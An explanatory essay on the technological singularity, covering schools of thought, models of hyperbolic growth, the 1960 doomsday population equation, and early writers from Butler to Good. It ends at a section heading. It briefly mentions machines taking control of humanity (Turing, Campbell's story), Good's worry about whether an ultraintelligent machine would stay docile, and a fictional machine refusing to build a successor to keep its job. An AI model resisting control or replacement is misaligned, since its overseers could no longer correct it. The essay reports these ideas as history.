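# The technological singularity: how the idea arose, and what it means for machines to surpass one person or all of humanity

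## What people mean by the singularity, and the two yardsticks behind it

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period when technical change, usually the work of machines more intelligent than people, ends human affairs as we know them. The idea took shape among mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers during the twentieth century. By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were saying it was near or had already begun. Like the writers before them, they used the word to mean different things.

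*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term then in use. One was the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth starts to slow. Another was progress that becomes infinite on a particular date, which few people, if any, think plausible. Many authors mixed several meanings, and some critics wanted to drop the word. Most of the discussion concerns accelerating change, a horizon past which prediction fails, or an intelligence explosion.

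### Three schools of thought

In a short essay from September 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), treated these meanings as separate schools of thought. Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a core claim and a strong claim, which is a much bolder version of the core claim.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up. People tend to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, so they expect too little. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which a forecaster can extend to predict with fair precision when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

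The event horizon school goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Humans have been the smartest beings on the planet for about a hundred thousand years, and human brains produced all of our technical and social progress. The school's core claim is that the future becomes different in kind once technology produces something smarter, through AI or through links between brains and computers. The strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. The name comes from black holes, whose event horizon is the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see. In Reason magazine's explanation of Vinge's comparison (2007), humanity would be to such an intelligence what an ant is to us.

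An intelligence explosion, an idea proposed by the British statistician I. J. Good, is a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest existing humans, those minds can produce better technology for improving minds. Yudkowsky illustrated this without AI. In his example, people whose brains had computer interfaces would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong version of the claim adds a condition borrowed from nuclear physics, that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to only 0.9 further ones, a single improvement would set off a chain of about ten in total and then die out. At 1.1, the chain would keep growing until something outside it, such as a physical limit, stopped it.

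The three core claims are compatible and support one another, but Yudkowsky complained that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. A forecaster might, for example, describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong horizon claim rules out such a forecast, because minds smarter than any forecaster will shape that world. The forecast also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, whereas the strong explosion claim implies a much faster one. The explosion and horizon claims are also in tension, although Yudkowsky did not spell this out, because saying that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits already predicts something about the world beyond the horizon.

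In a note, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the division useful. It works better for sorting claims than for sorting people. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, objected that Vinge belongs as much to the explosion school as to the horizon school, and Sandberg also found several meanings in Vinge's best-known essay.

Of the three strong claims, absolute unpredictability is the easiest to attack. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not predict its moves, because anyone who could would have played chess as well as it did. They still knew that it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general point that a forecaster facing a very capable program can be less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* makes the same point with Stockfish, a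 modern chess program. This argument only helps a forecaster who knows the machine's goal, and in chess the programmers chose the goal. Vinge's own position was milder than the strong claim. His notes for a talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), describe what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before.

### Two kinds of growth

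Vinge also explains the choice of word in his notes. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and nothing has to become infinite there. Sandberg complained that people dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible because they think it requires an infinity. Their mistake comes from confusing two patterns of growth.

A quantity that grows exponentially increases at a constant percentage rate, so it always takes the same time to double. If it doubles every year, it is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, but it never becomes infinite. An exponential curve also has no special point, since every stretch looks like every other at a different scale. Anyone who uses such a curve to date a singularity therefore has to decide separately how much change counts as enough.

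In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. The formula then reaches infinity on a fixed date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. Researchers who use such models, he writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), expect them to stop matching reality before that date. A hyperbola could still be the best description of events for a while, and because it climbs so steeply, even a short period could cover an enormous range of capability.

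Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems, might produce this sort of growth. Ord uses the term very broadly, to cover everything from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, even if the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the dramatic version. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Chan and colleagues use that phrase for AI progress, driven by AI itself, speeding up so much that years of advances happen within months. Their definition doesn't require hyperbolic growth, so a large speed-up that then levelled off would satisfy it.

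Whether the loop can produce a true finite-time singularity depends partly on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. If building and testing each new system always took three months, only four rounds would fit into a year. Each round might bring a huge improvement, but a finite number of finite improvements never adds up to infinity. For a true finite-time singularity, the rounds must keep getting shorter, towards zero. Most people who speak of the singularity don't mean anything this exact. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that the word has come to mean the outcome of any very rapid rise in AI, whether or not the mathematics contains a singularity.

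### The individual threshold

Both the horizon and the explosion depend on machines becoming smarter than humans, which can mean smarter than one human or smarter than all of humanity working together. The individual threshold is the point at which a machine surpasses even the most able person. Many authors set this threshold lower, at a typical person, and some set it higher than "smarter than one human" suggests.

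Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system about as capable as a typical person across most mental tasks. Definitions differ on who that person is. Genewein and colleagues mean roughly the median human. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing AI against a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked for a system that can do nearly every cognitive task humans can do, which is a higher standard because no single person can do all of them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects several of these definitions, arguing that human thinking is not general.

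A scale of AGI levels by Morris and colleagues shows how far a system can surpass the typical person. In the version printed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

Machines could outperform everybody in two ways. A different specialised machine might beat the best person in each field. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are specialised in this way, and Genewein and colleagues refuse to call either of them superintelligent. Or one machine might beat the best person in every field, which no human has ever done. Good described this second case in 1965, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual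 activities of any person, however clever.

An intelligence explosion may not require a machine that meets Good's definition. In Good's argument, the loop starts with the design of better machines, which is one field among many. A system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else could in principle start the loop long before it met that definition.

### The collective threshold

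Almost nothing that makes humanity powerful is the work of one person. Vinge wrote in the 2005 notes that humanity is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. The collective threshold is the point at which machines surpass what humanity, or a large organised part of it, can do together. There are several ways to measure it.

The simplest way to compare machines with all of humanity is to add up brains. This means estimating how much processing a human brain does per second, multiplying by the number of people alive, and asking when computers will match the total. The method is attractive because its result can be compared with trends in hardware. But it ignores how the capacity is used. Eight billion brains are not working on one problem, and a computer with the same capacity may be running poor software.

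Another approach compares machines with organised institutions such as a company or a scientific field. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a system that beats large groups of human experts at virtually every task. They specify tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system should reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The comparison fixes the technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on whatever humans can currently do keeps moving. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then handing it the task.

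One can also look at results and ask whether machines have done something that humanity tried and failed to do. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs in 2026 that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force acting on the fluid, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. Such results are hard to dispute, but how much they show about the collective threshold depends on how hard people had tried, because a problem may stay open through neglect as well as difficulty. A machine could also settle a famous conjecture and still be unable to do other things people do, such as run a hospital.

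Writers who use "superintelligence" do not always make clear which yardstick they mean. Danaylov's collection includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", which plainly compares it with individuals. Bostrom's 2014 definition, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes, requires greatly exceeding "the cognitive performance of humans", which could mean each human or all humans together.

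### One machine in a large institute

The two thresholds can be far apart. Suppose a research institute with 1,000 staff has a machine that does every task better than any of them but takes as long as a person would. Because it needs no sleep or weekends, it works about as many hours a week as four people on 40-hour contracts. The machine has passed the individual threshold on its most demanding reading, but it has increased the amount of work the institute does by less than half of one per cent.

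That changes once the machine can be copied or run faster. About 240 copies would work as many hours as the whole staff, and so would 24 copies running at ten times human speed. A copy of a program can include everything the original has learned, whereas a new human researcher takes decades to raise and train. Cost may not be an obstacle for long either. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. If it fell fourfold each year for four years, the money that once ran one copy would run 256.

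An institute's output depends on more than the number of hours worked. If a problem needs one exceptional idea, the first machine might solve it alone even if the 1,000 staff never would. Other work depends on cell cultures or construction, which more copies would not speed up. The copies would also have to divide up the work and keep track of what each had done. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much groups of AI systems gain from growing larger.

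## Accelerating history and a population equation that ended in 2026

The oldest version of the singularity does not require an intelligent machine. Its proponents saw change accelerating through history and asked where the trend would end. They described faster growth in the knowledge, industry or population of humanity as a whole, so their measure of change was collective from the start.

### Condorcet and Adams

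Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. The claim makes most sense if an intelligence explosion is defined broadly. In *Back to the Future*, Prasad writes that an intelligence explosion requires many beliefs to become much more likely to be true, perhaps almost certain, within a fairly short time. Condorcet had a model of how a group of people could meet this condition, which mathematicians now call Condorcet's jury theorem.

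Suppose the members of a group each answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101, and the figure approaches 100 as the group grows. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong more often as the group grows. Adding members who copy one another's answers does not make the majority more accurate.

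The theorem is an early proof that a group can know more than any of its members. But an explosion in Good's sense needs feedback, and the theorem has none, since a correct answer today does not make the voters better at answering tomorrow. One would have to add feedback, for example by assuming that each generation's discoveries improve the education of the next. Prasad's claim therefore holds best if "intelligence explosion" means a rapid rise in what a society knows, whatever causes it.

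The American historian Henry Adams tried to quantify the acceleration. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, extrapolating from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought, which he believed progressed as regularly as a body obeying the laws of motion. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

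Coal output alone could not produce that line, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite. Adams also applied a pattern found in tons of coal to human thought, which nobody knew how to measure.

### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" comes from a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer. Von Neumann died in February 1957, and Ulam, his friend of 25 years, recalled the conversation in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article published in 1958. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed, in Ulam's words, to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

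The remark claims only that technology is accelerating, that the acceleration appears to lead to a break, and that life would be different afterward. It gives no date, doesn't mention thinking machines, and doesn't predict extinction, since human affairs could continue in some unfamiliar form. Later accounts are firmer. Prasad writes that von Neumann claimed progress was approaching a "mathematical singularity", whereas Ulam wrote only that it appeared to be approaching an essential singularity.

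"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. Near such a point, a function swings so wildly that it comes as close as you like to every possible value, rather than simply heading for infinity. If von Neumann meant the phrase strictly, he was describing a breakdown of prediction, which is closer to Vinge's horizon than to a curve shooting upwards. But we can't infer much from the exact wording, because it is Ulam's, and von Neumann died before the article appeared, so he could not correct it. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described a first draft of the article as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes.

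### The doomsday equation

Two years after Ulam's article, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) described a singularity with an equation and a date in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*. The three, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, asked how a population grows when its members can communicate.

They started from the standard models. If births exceed deaths by the same amount per head every year, a population grows exponentially. If crowding makes life harder, growth per head falls as numbers rise, and the population follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Biologists had found that curve in populations of fruit flies kept in milk bottles and bacteria grown in dishes.

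The three argued that humans might behave differently. Creatures that cannot communicate compete with one another for food and space, while those that can communicate form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. Each additional member could then make the coalition more effective, so that growth per head rises as the population grows. The paper calls this growth per head (births minus deaths) "productivity" and treats it as a rough reflection of living standards.

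Suppose growth per head is proportional to N^(1/m), where N is the population and m is a number to be found from the data. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = cN^(1 + 1/m)

The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^m

where c and K are constants and t is the date. As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The authors called t₀ "doomsday".

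To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, covering about 100 generations from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They threw out figures that seemed merely to repeat one another. The best fit gave:

- t₀ = 2026.87, with an error of 5.50 years either way
- m = 0.990, with an error of 0.009
- K = 179 billion, with an error of 14 billion

The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, which is a close fit for two thousand years of patchy data.

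Because m is so close to 1, the result is easy to use. To get the population in any year, divide 179 billion by roughly the number of years left until doomsday. Total growth is proportional to about the square of the population, so twice as many people add four times as many new people each year. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. That was about 34 years in 1960, and it would have been about five years in 2016. (The paper itself prints a factor of 0.445 where its own general formula gives 0.50, which is why some accounts put the doubling time in 1960 at 30 years.)

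The famous date fits the calculation, since 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls in mid-November and the 13th is a Friday. But with an error of five and a half years, the data supported only a date sometime between 2021 and 2032.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also argued that its prediction was stable. Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years with the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. These tests are weaker than they sound, because von Foerster, Mora and Amiot chose the form of the equation knowing how population had grown in the later centuries. Run backwards, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They enjoyed this result and explained that the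 assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back.

### How the population left the curve

The formula's values for the start of three years show what happened next.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | about 8.2 billion |

One day before doomsday, the formula gives a population of about 62 trillion, with about two square metres of land per person. The paper predicted this kind of crowding, saying that its authors' great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

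The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the equation's projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow at an ever faster rate, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3.7 per cent in 2000 and over 50 per cent in 2025. But real growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The totals still roughly matched for a few decades because the peak, about 2 per cent, was above the formula's rate at the time, and the real population started slightly above the curve.

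The cause was a fall in the global birth rate, which according to Shendruk is now roughly half what it was in 1960. In the equation, a larger and better-connected population lives better and therefore grows faster. But people whose lives improved began to have fewer children. A larger and better-connected population may well still live better, and nothing in the population figures shows that people stopped making one another more productive in the ordinary economic sense.

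Other evidence suggests that the equation was at least partly right about the past. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. Kremer's model, in which population and technology drive each other, also produces a hyperbola.

In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found hyperbolic growth in a shorter stretch of history. The paper plots one divided by the population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If population equals a constant divided by the time left until the singularity, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero on the singularity's date. Growth was slow and exponential at first, then faster, and became hyperbolic only from about 1700. Extended forwards, that hyperbola points to 2030, close to the 2026 date published in 1960. Yakovenko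 connects the hyperbola's start with the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels, whereas von Foerster and colleagues had credited communication over the whole two thousand years. Because these different explanations go with almost the same date, a close fit does not settle which is right.

In the twenty-first century the line bends away before reaching zero. Yakovenko's adjusted curve replaces the singularity with a population peak around 2030. That forecast calls for some caution because it again extends a fitted curve past the data, and a population with many young people can keep growing for decades after families become small. The direction of change is less doubtful. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) found that global fertility has probably fallen below the replacement rate, the number of births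 per woman that keeps a population steady, for the first time.

### A joke and a warning

The paper returned to the news as the date approached. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate "dead wrong". The world has about 8.3 billion people, and demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

Others thought the authors had never meant the date seriously. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the choice of day was a joke. MacEachern also doubted that the authors expected humanity to end that day, and thought the theatrical presentation had made a difficult mathematical paper memorable. The paper's subtitle is conditional, stating that the population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it has for two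 millennia.

*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) replied to a new article in *Science* by Javier Birchenall that reviewed the model's successes and eventual failure. Rocha, whose early career von Foerster had supported, recalled from their conversations that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek but had a serious purpose. It was meant to show that the population could not be treated as stable, and that people should act before the planet's limits forced a change. Rocha also saw a larger argument in von Foerster's paper, that past data cannot predict a complex system able to regulate itself.

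The paper supports the first of these readings well. Its last part proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady, as a thermostat holds a temperature, by cutting the birth rate to about half, or just over two children per family. It mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and includes a joke about sending people into space without a permit to return. The world's birth rate has since roughly halved, mostly without such measures. Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does not allow for this, but the discussion that follows it is largely about how to bring about smaller families.

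Rocha's larger argument, that the authors thought extrapolation was hopeless, is harder to find in the text. They wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they expected "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations.

### Below, at and above the critical exponent

The doomsday equation belongs to a family that researchers now use to model AI systems improving AI systems. Let A be some measure of ability, and let

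dA/dt = kAʳ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r determines how strongly current ability feeds back into growth. If r is 0, there is no feedback and A grows by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed of growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. For the world's population, von Foerster's fit corresponds to an r of about 2.01.

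The table shows three cases. In each, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so all three begin at the same speed, a tenth of a unit per year.

| Years elapsed | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

Halfway through, the three columns are so similar that anyone with noisy data might pick the wrong one. The last column follows A = 10/(10 − t), and its shrinking doubling times add up to exactly ten years.

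In this family, every r above 1 leads to infinity on some date. With the same starting values, the date is 1/(0.1 × (r − 1)) years away, which is ten years for r = 2, twenty for r = 1.5 and a hundred for r = 1.1. Ord shows that the apparent sharp boundary at r = 1, between ordinary exponential growth and a singularity, comes from the choice of formula.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

Ord lets the speed of growth be any function of present ability, dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to climb from its starting value A₀ to infinity. Where the speed is f(A), each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all of these times gives the date of the singularity:

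t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity on that date; otherwise it never does. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition, and adds that f(A) must stay positive throughout, since otherwise growth would stall. For the last column of the table, the integral of 1/(0.1A²) from 1 to infinity is 10, as expected. For exponential growth, the integral is infinite.

The important case between these two is f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The speed of growth rises faster than A itself, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is infinite, so there is no singularity.

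If A starts at 2, it reaches 4 after 0.69 units of time, 8 after another 0.41 and 16 after another 0.29. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but so slowly that the sum of the doubling times grows without limit, just as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on eventually passes any number. A therefore stays finite on every date, although it grows enormously, to about 168 after two units of time, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

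So evidence that doubling times are getting shorter, or even heading for zero, does not establish that a curve has a singularity. Ord suggests that growth might follow such an in-between path if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this type because it avoids an infinity. But Ord admits that only a narrow range of functions would produce such growth, and that a modest tendency for ideas to become harder to find would push growth out of that range.

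### The time each round takes

The equations so far assume that every gain feeds back at once, but real loops take time. Ord's example is a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl builds up in steps of that length. In AI development, each round of feedback could take months or years.

The delay keeps growth finite. Take the equation that reached infinity in ten years, but let improvements arrive once a year, so that each year A grows by 0.1 × A² and then stays fixed until the next. After ten years A is only about 6.1. It passes 16,000 in year fifteen and 26 million in year sixteen, and it eventually outgrows any exponential, but it never becomes infinite if the generation time stays fixed at a year.

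Under Ord's theorem, growth that comes in rounds produces a singularity exactly when the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Greatly exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose the first round takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times have no finite total, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. But if round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, then A reaches infinity on a fixed date. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of an AI research community meets both conditions, with each round taking half as long as the one before.

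The theorem also explains why the doomsday equation would have failed even if nobody had chosen a smaller family, because people cannot reproduce arbitrarily fast. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so if every one of them had a baby every year, the population could grow by only about 25 per cent a year. The equation's growth rate passed that limit around the start of 2023. By the end of 2025, the equation implied that the population would double in about five months, which is shorter than a pregnancy.

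Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time for AI arbitrarily close to zero. Each AI system might speed up the training of its successor, but at some point training would stop getting shorter. With that limit, a strong feedback loop would normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Such growth could still be very fast, since A increased more than a thousandfold in a single step of the yearly example above.

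Researchers expect such equations to fail before the date when they reach infinity. Ord compares this to bacteria growing in a confined space, where growth looks exponential at first but slows with crowding, producing an S-shaped curve. A hyperbola could be the early part of a similar curve, and physicists often take an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over by then. The level reached before growth departs from the hyperbola matters more than the date. World population stopped following its hyperbola in the 1990s at about five and a half billion people, after roughly doubling since 1960. Hyperbolic growth in machine ability might also end decades before the predicted date, or it might continue until ability had grown a millionfold, and we can't tell which from the equation alone.

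## Machines that surpass any person, then a research community, 1863 to 1985

The doomsday equation was based on people making one another more productive. In an older line of thought, machines overtake the people who build them. Writers who took this view nearly always compared the machine with one person, but in 1985 one of them calculated what might happen once machines matched a whole research community.

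### Butler, Campbell and Turing

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler under the pen name "Cellarius" (Butler, 1863). Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals. He thought people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that over the ages humans would become the inferior race. He compared machines with an individual, "the best and wisest man", as much in morals as in intellect, since he expected them to be free of greed and jealousy.

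Butler's machines needed human help to improve. Machines already helped to make other machines in 1863, but he expected people to do most of the work of breeding new machines for a very long time. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. It's hard to tell how serious he was, because the letter also discusses a fertile union between two steam engines. He reworked the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines.

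In *The Last Evolution* (1932), the American science-fiction writer John W. Campbell imagined machines that build better versions of themselves without human breeders. Aliens without such machines attack the Earth, and the Earth's machines redesign themselves fast enough to win, but only after every human has died. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* quotes a scientist in the story, who explains that a machine can "change far more swiftly than life". The story already contains the feedback loop of rapid self-improvement, but as fiction it didn't have to show that the loop would work.

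The British computing pioneer Alan Turing (1951) suggested in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme in Manchester, that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they began to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He expected them to take control eventually, and mentioned *Erewhon*. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, people would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

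Turing did not explain in any detail why machines that had matched people would then far surpass them. I. J. Good, who had worked with him as a wartime codebreaker, offered a reason.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good first set out the idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that people could put to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race. He suspected that no artificial brain would be very useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, little time would pass between having no very good machines and having a great many superb ones.

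His best-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes up only a few lines of the paper. Written out in full, it has six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
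2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and so on.
5. The result would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

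Good left the fourth step implicit, as Ord points out. The fifth step depends on how large each improvement is. If the first redesign made a machine 10 per cent better, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, no later machine would be more than about a fifth better than the first.

A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy uses computer chess to raise this doubt. Over more than thirty years, hardware and algorithms improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess skill, rose linearly. If exponentially better inputs bring only steady gains, there may be no explosion. But whether the gains look steady depends on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about the same amount.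 A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Good's argument concerns skill at designing machines, which neither scale measures.

Good answered two objections. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

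That reply assumes that intelligence rises steeply with the size of the machine, and Good gave no calculation to support it. In a note in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had considered the opposite possibility, that a brain might become impossible to organise past a certain number of neurons, just as businesses and countries can be too large. This would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are, but he preferred simpler explanations, such as that a larger head would make humans top-heavy.

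### Docility, survival and a missed forecast

Writers often leave out the condition at the end of Good's argument. James Barrat complained about this in an extract that Gizmodo published, and Chalmers's quotation from Good stops just before it. The omission changes the meaning, because Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to explain how to control it and did not claim to know how himself. People could trust that explanation only if the machine was already docile when they asked. Good had earlier proposed giving the machines the aim of serving human beings and, eventually, having just one machine, under the control of the United Nations.

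Good still wanted such a machine soon. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building one early, and he hoped it would solve problems "created by microbes and men". He estimated its worth by comparing it with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who someone had calculated was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good thought that a million times as much, a "megakeynes", might not be an extravagant estimate for the machine, but he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

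Good's first two forecasts pointed to the late 1970s. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, to within a factor of one and a half, or between about 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the whole development. In the 1965 paper he named no year, but thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but nobody had built a machine that surpassed everyone at chess, mathematics, conversation and everything else.

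He was much better at guessing what kind of machine would make progress than at guessing the date. He expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working in parallel, which would learn partly from reward and punishment and be very good at using ordinary language. Apart from the tiny radio transmitters that he thought might connect the artificial neurons, this is a fair description of today's leading systems.

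### Who designs the machines?

Good's definition compares the machine with any one man, but the third step of his argument requires it to surpass whoever designs machines. In Chalmers's later restatement, if humans designed the first machine, and it is better than humans at design, then it can design something better than itself. The inference holds if a single person designed the first machine, but communities design computers, and a machine that surpasses each member of a community may not surpass the community as a whole.

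Good's paper was openly speculative and contained no blueprint, yet it cited more than a hundred works on subjects from brain anatomy to information retrieval. Building the machine would have required far more people, including theorists, programmers and manufacturers. A single machine could be better than each of them and still accomplish less than all of them together, like the machine in the institute with 1,000 staff. Later critics developed this into the objection that civilisation, rather than any individual brain, designs such machines.

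Good could reply that his machine *far* surpasses each person, and that a machine far enough ahead might out-design thousands of engineers. But he does not specify in his definition how far is far enough. He could also reply that the machine could join the engineers, who should do better with its help than without it. That would give some acceleration, though perhaps only a little.

Good gave the most promising reply in his 1962 essay. He thought it would be economical for machines to communicate so well that they acted as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members have to use "the slow medium of speech". If the connection were tight enough, he wrote, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. An ultraintelligent machine could then itself be a community. This only works with enough machines, though, and Good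 didn't calculate how many would be needed or how long they would take to build.

### Solomonoff's milestones

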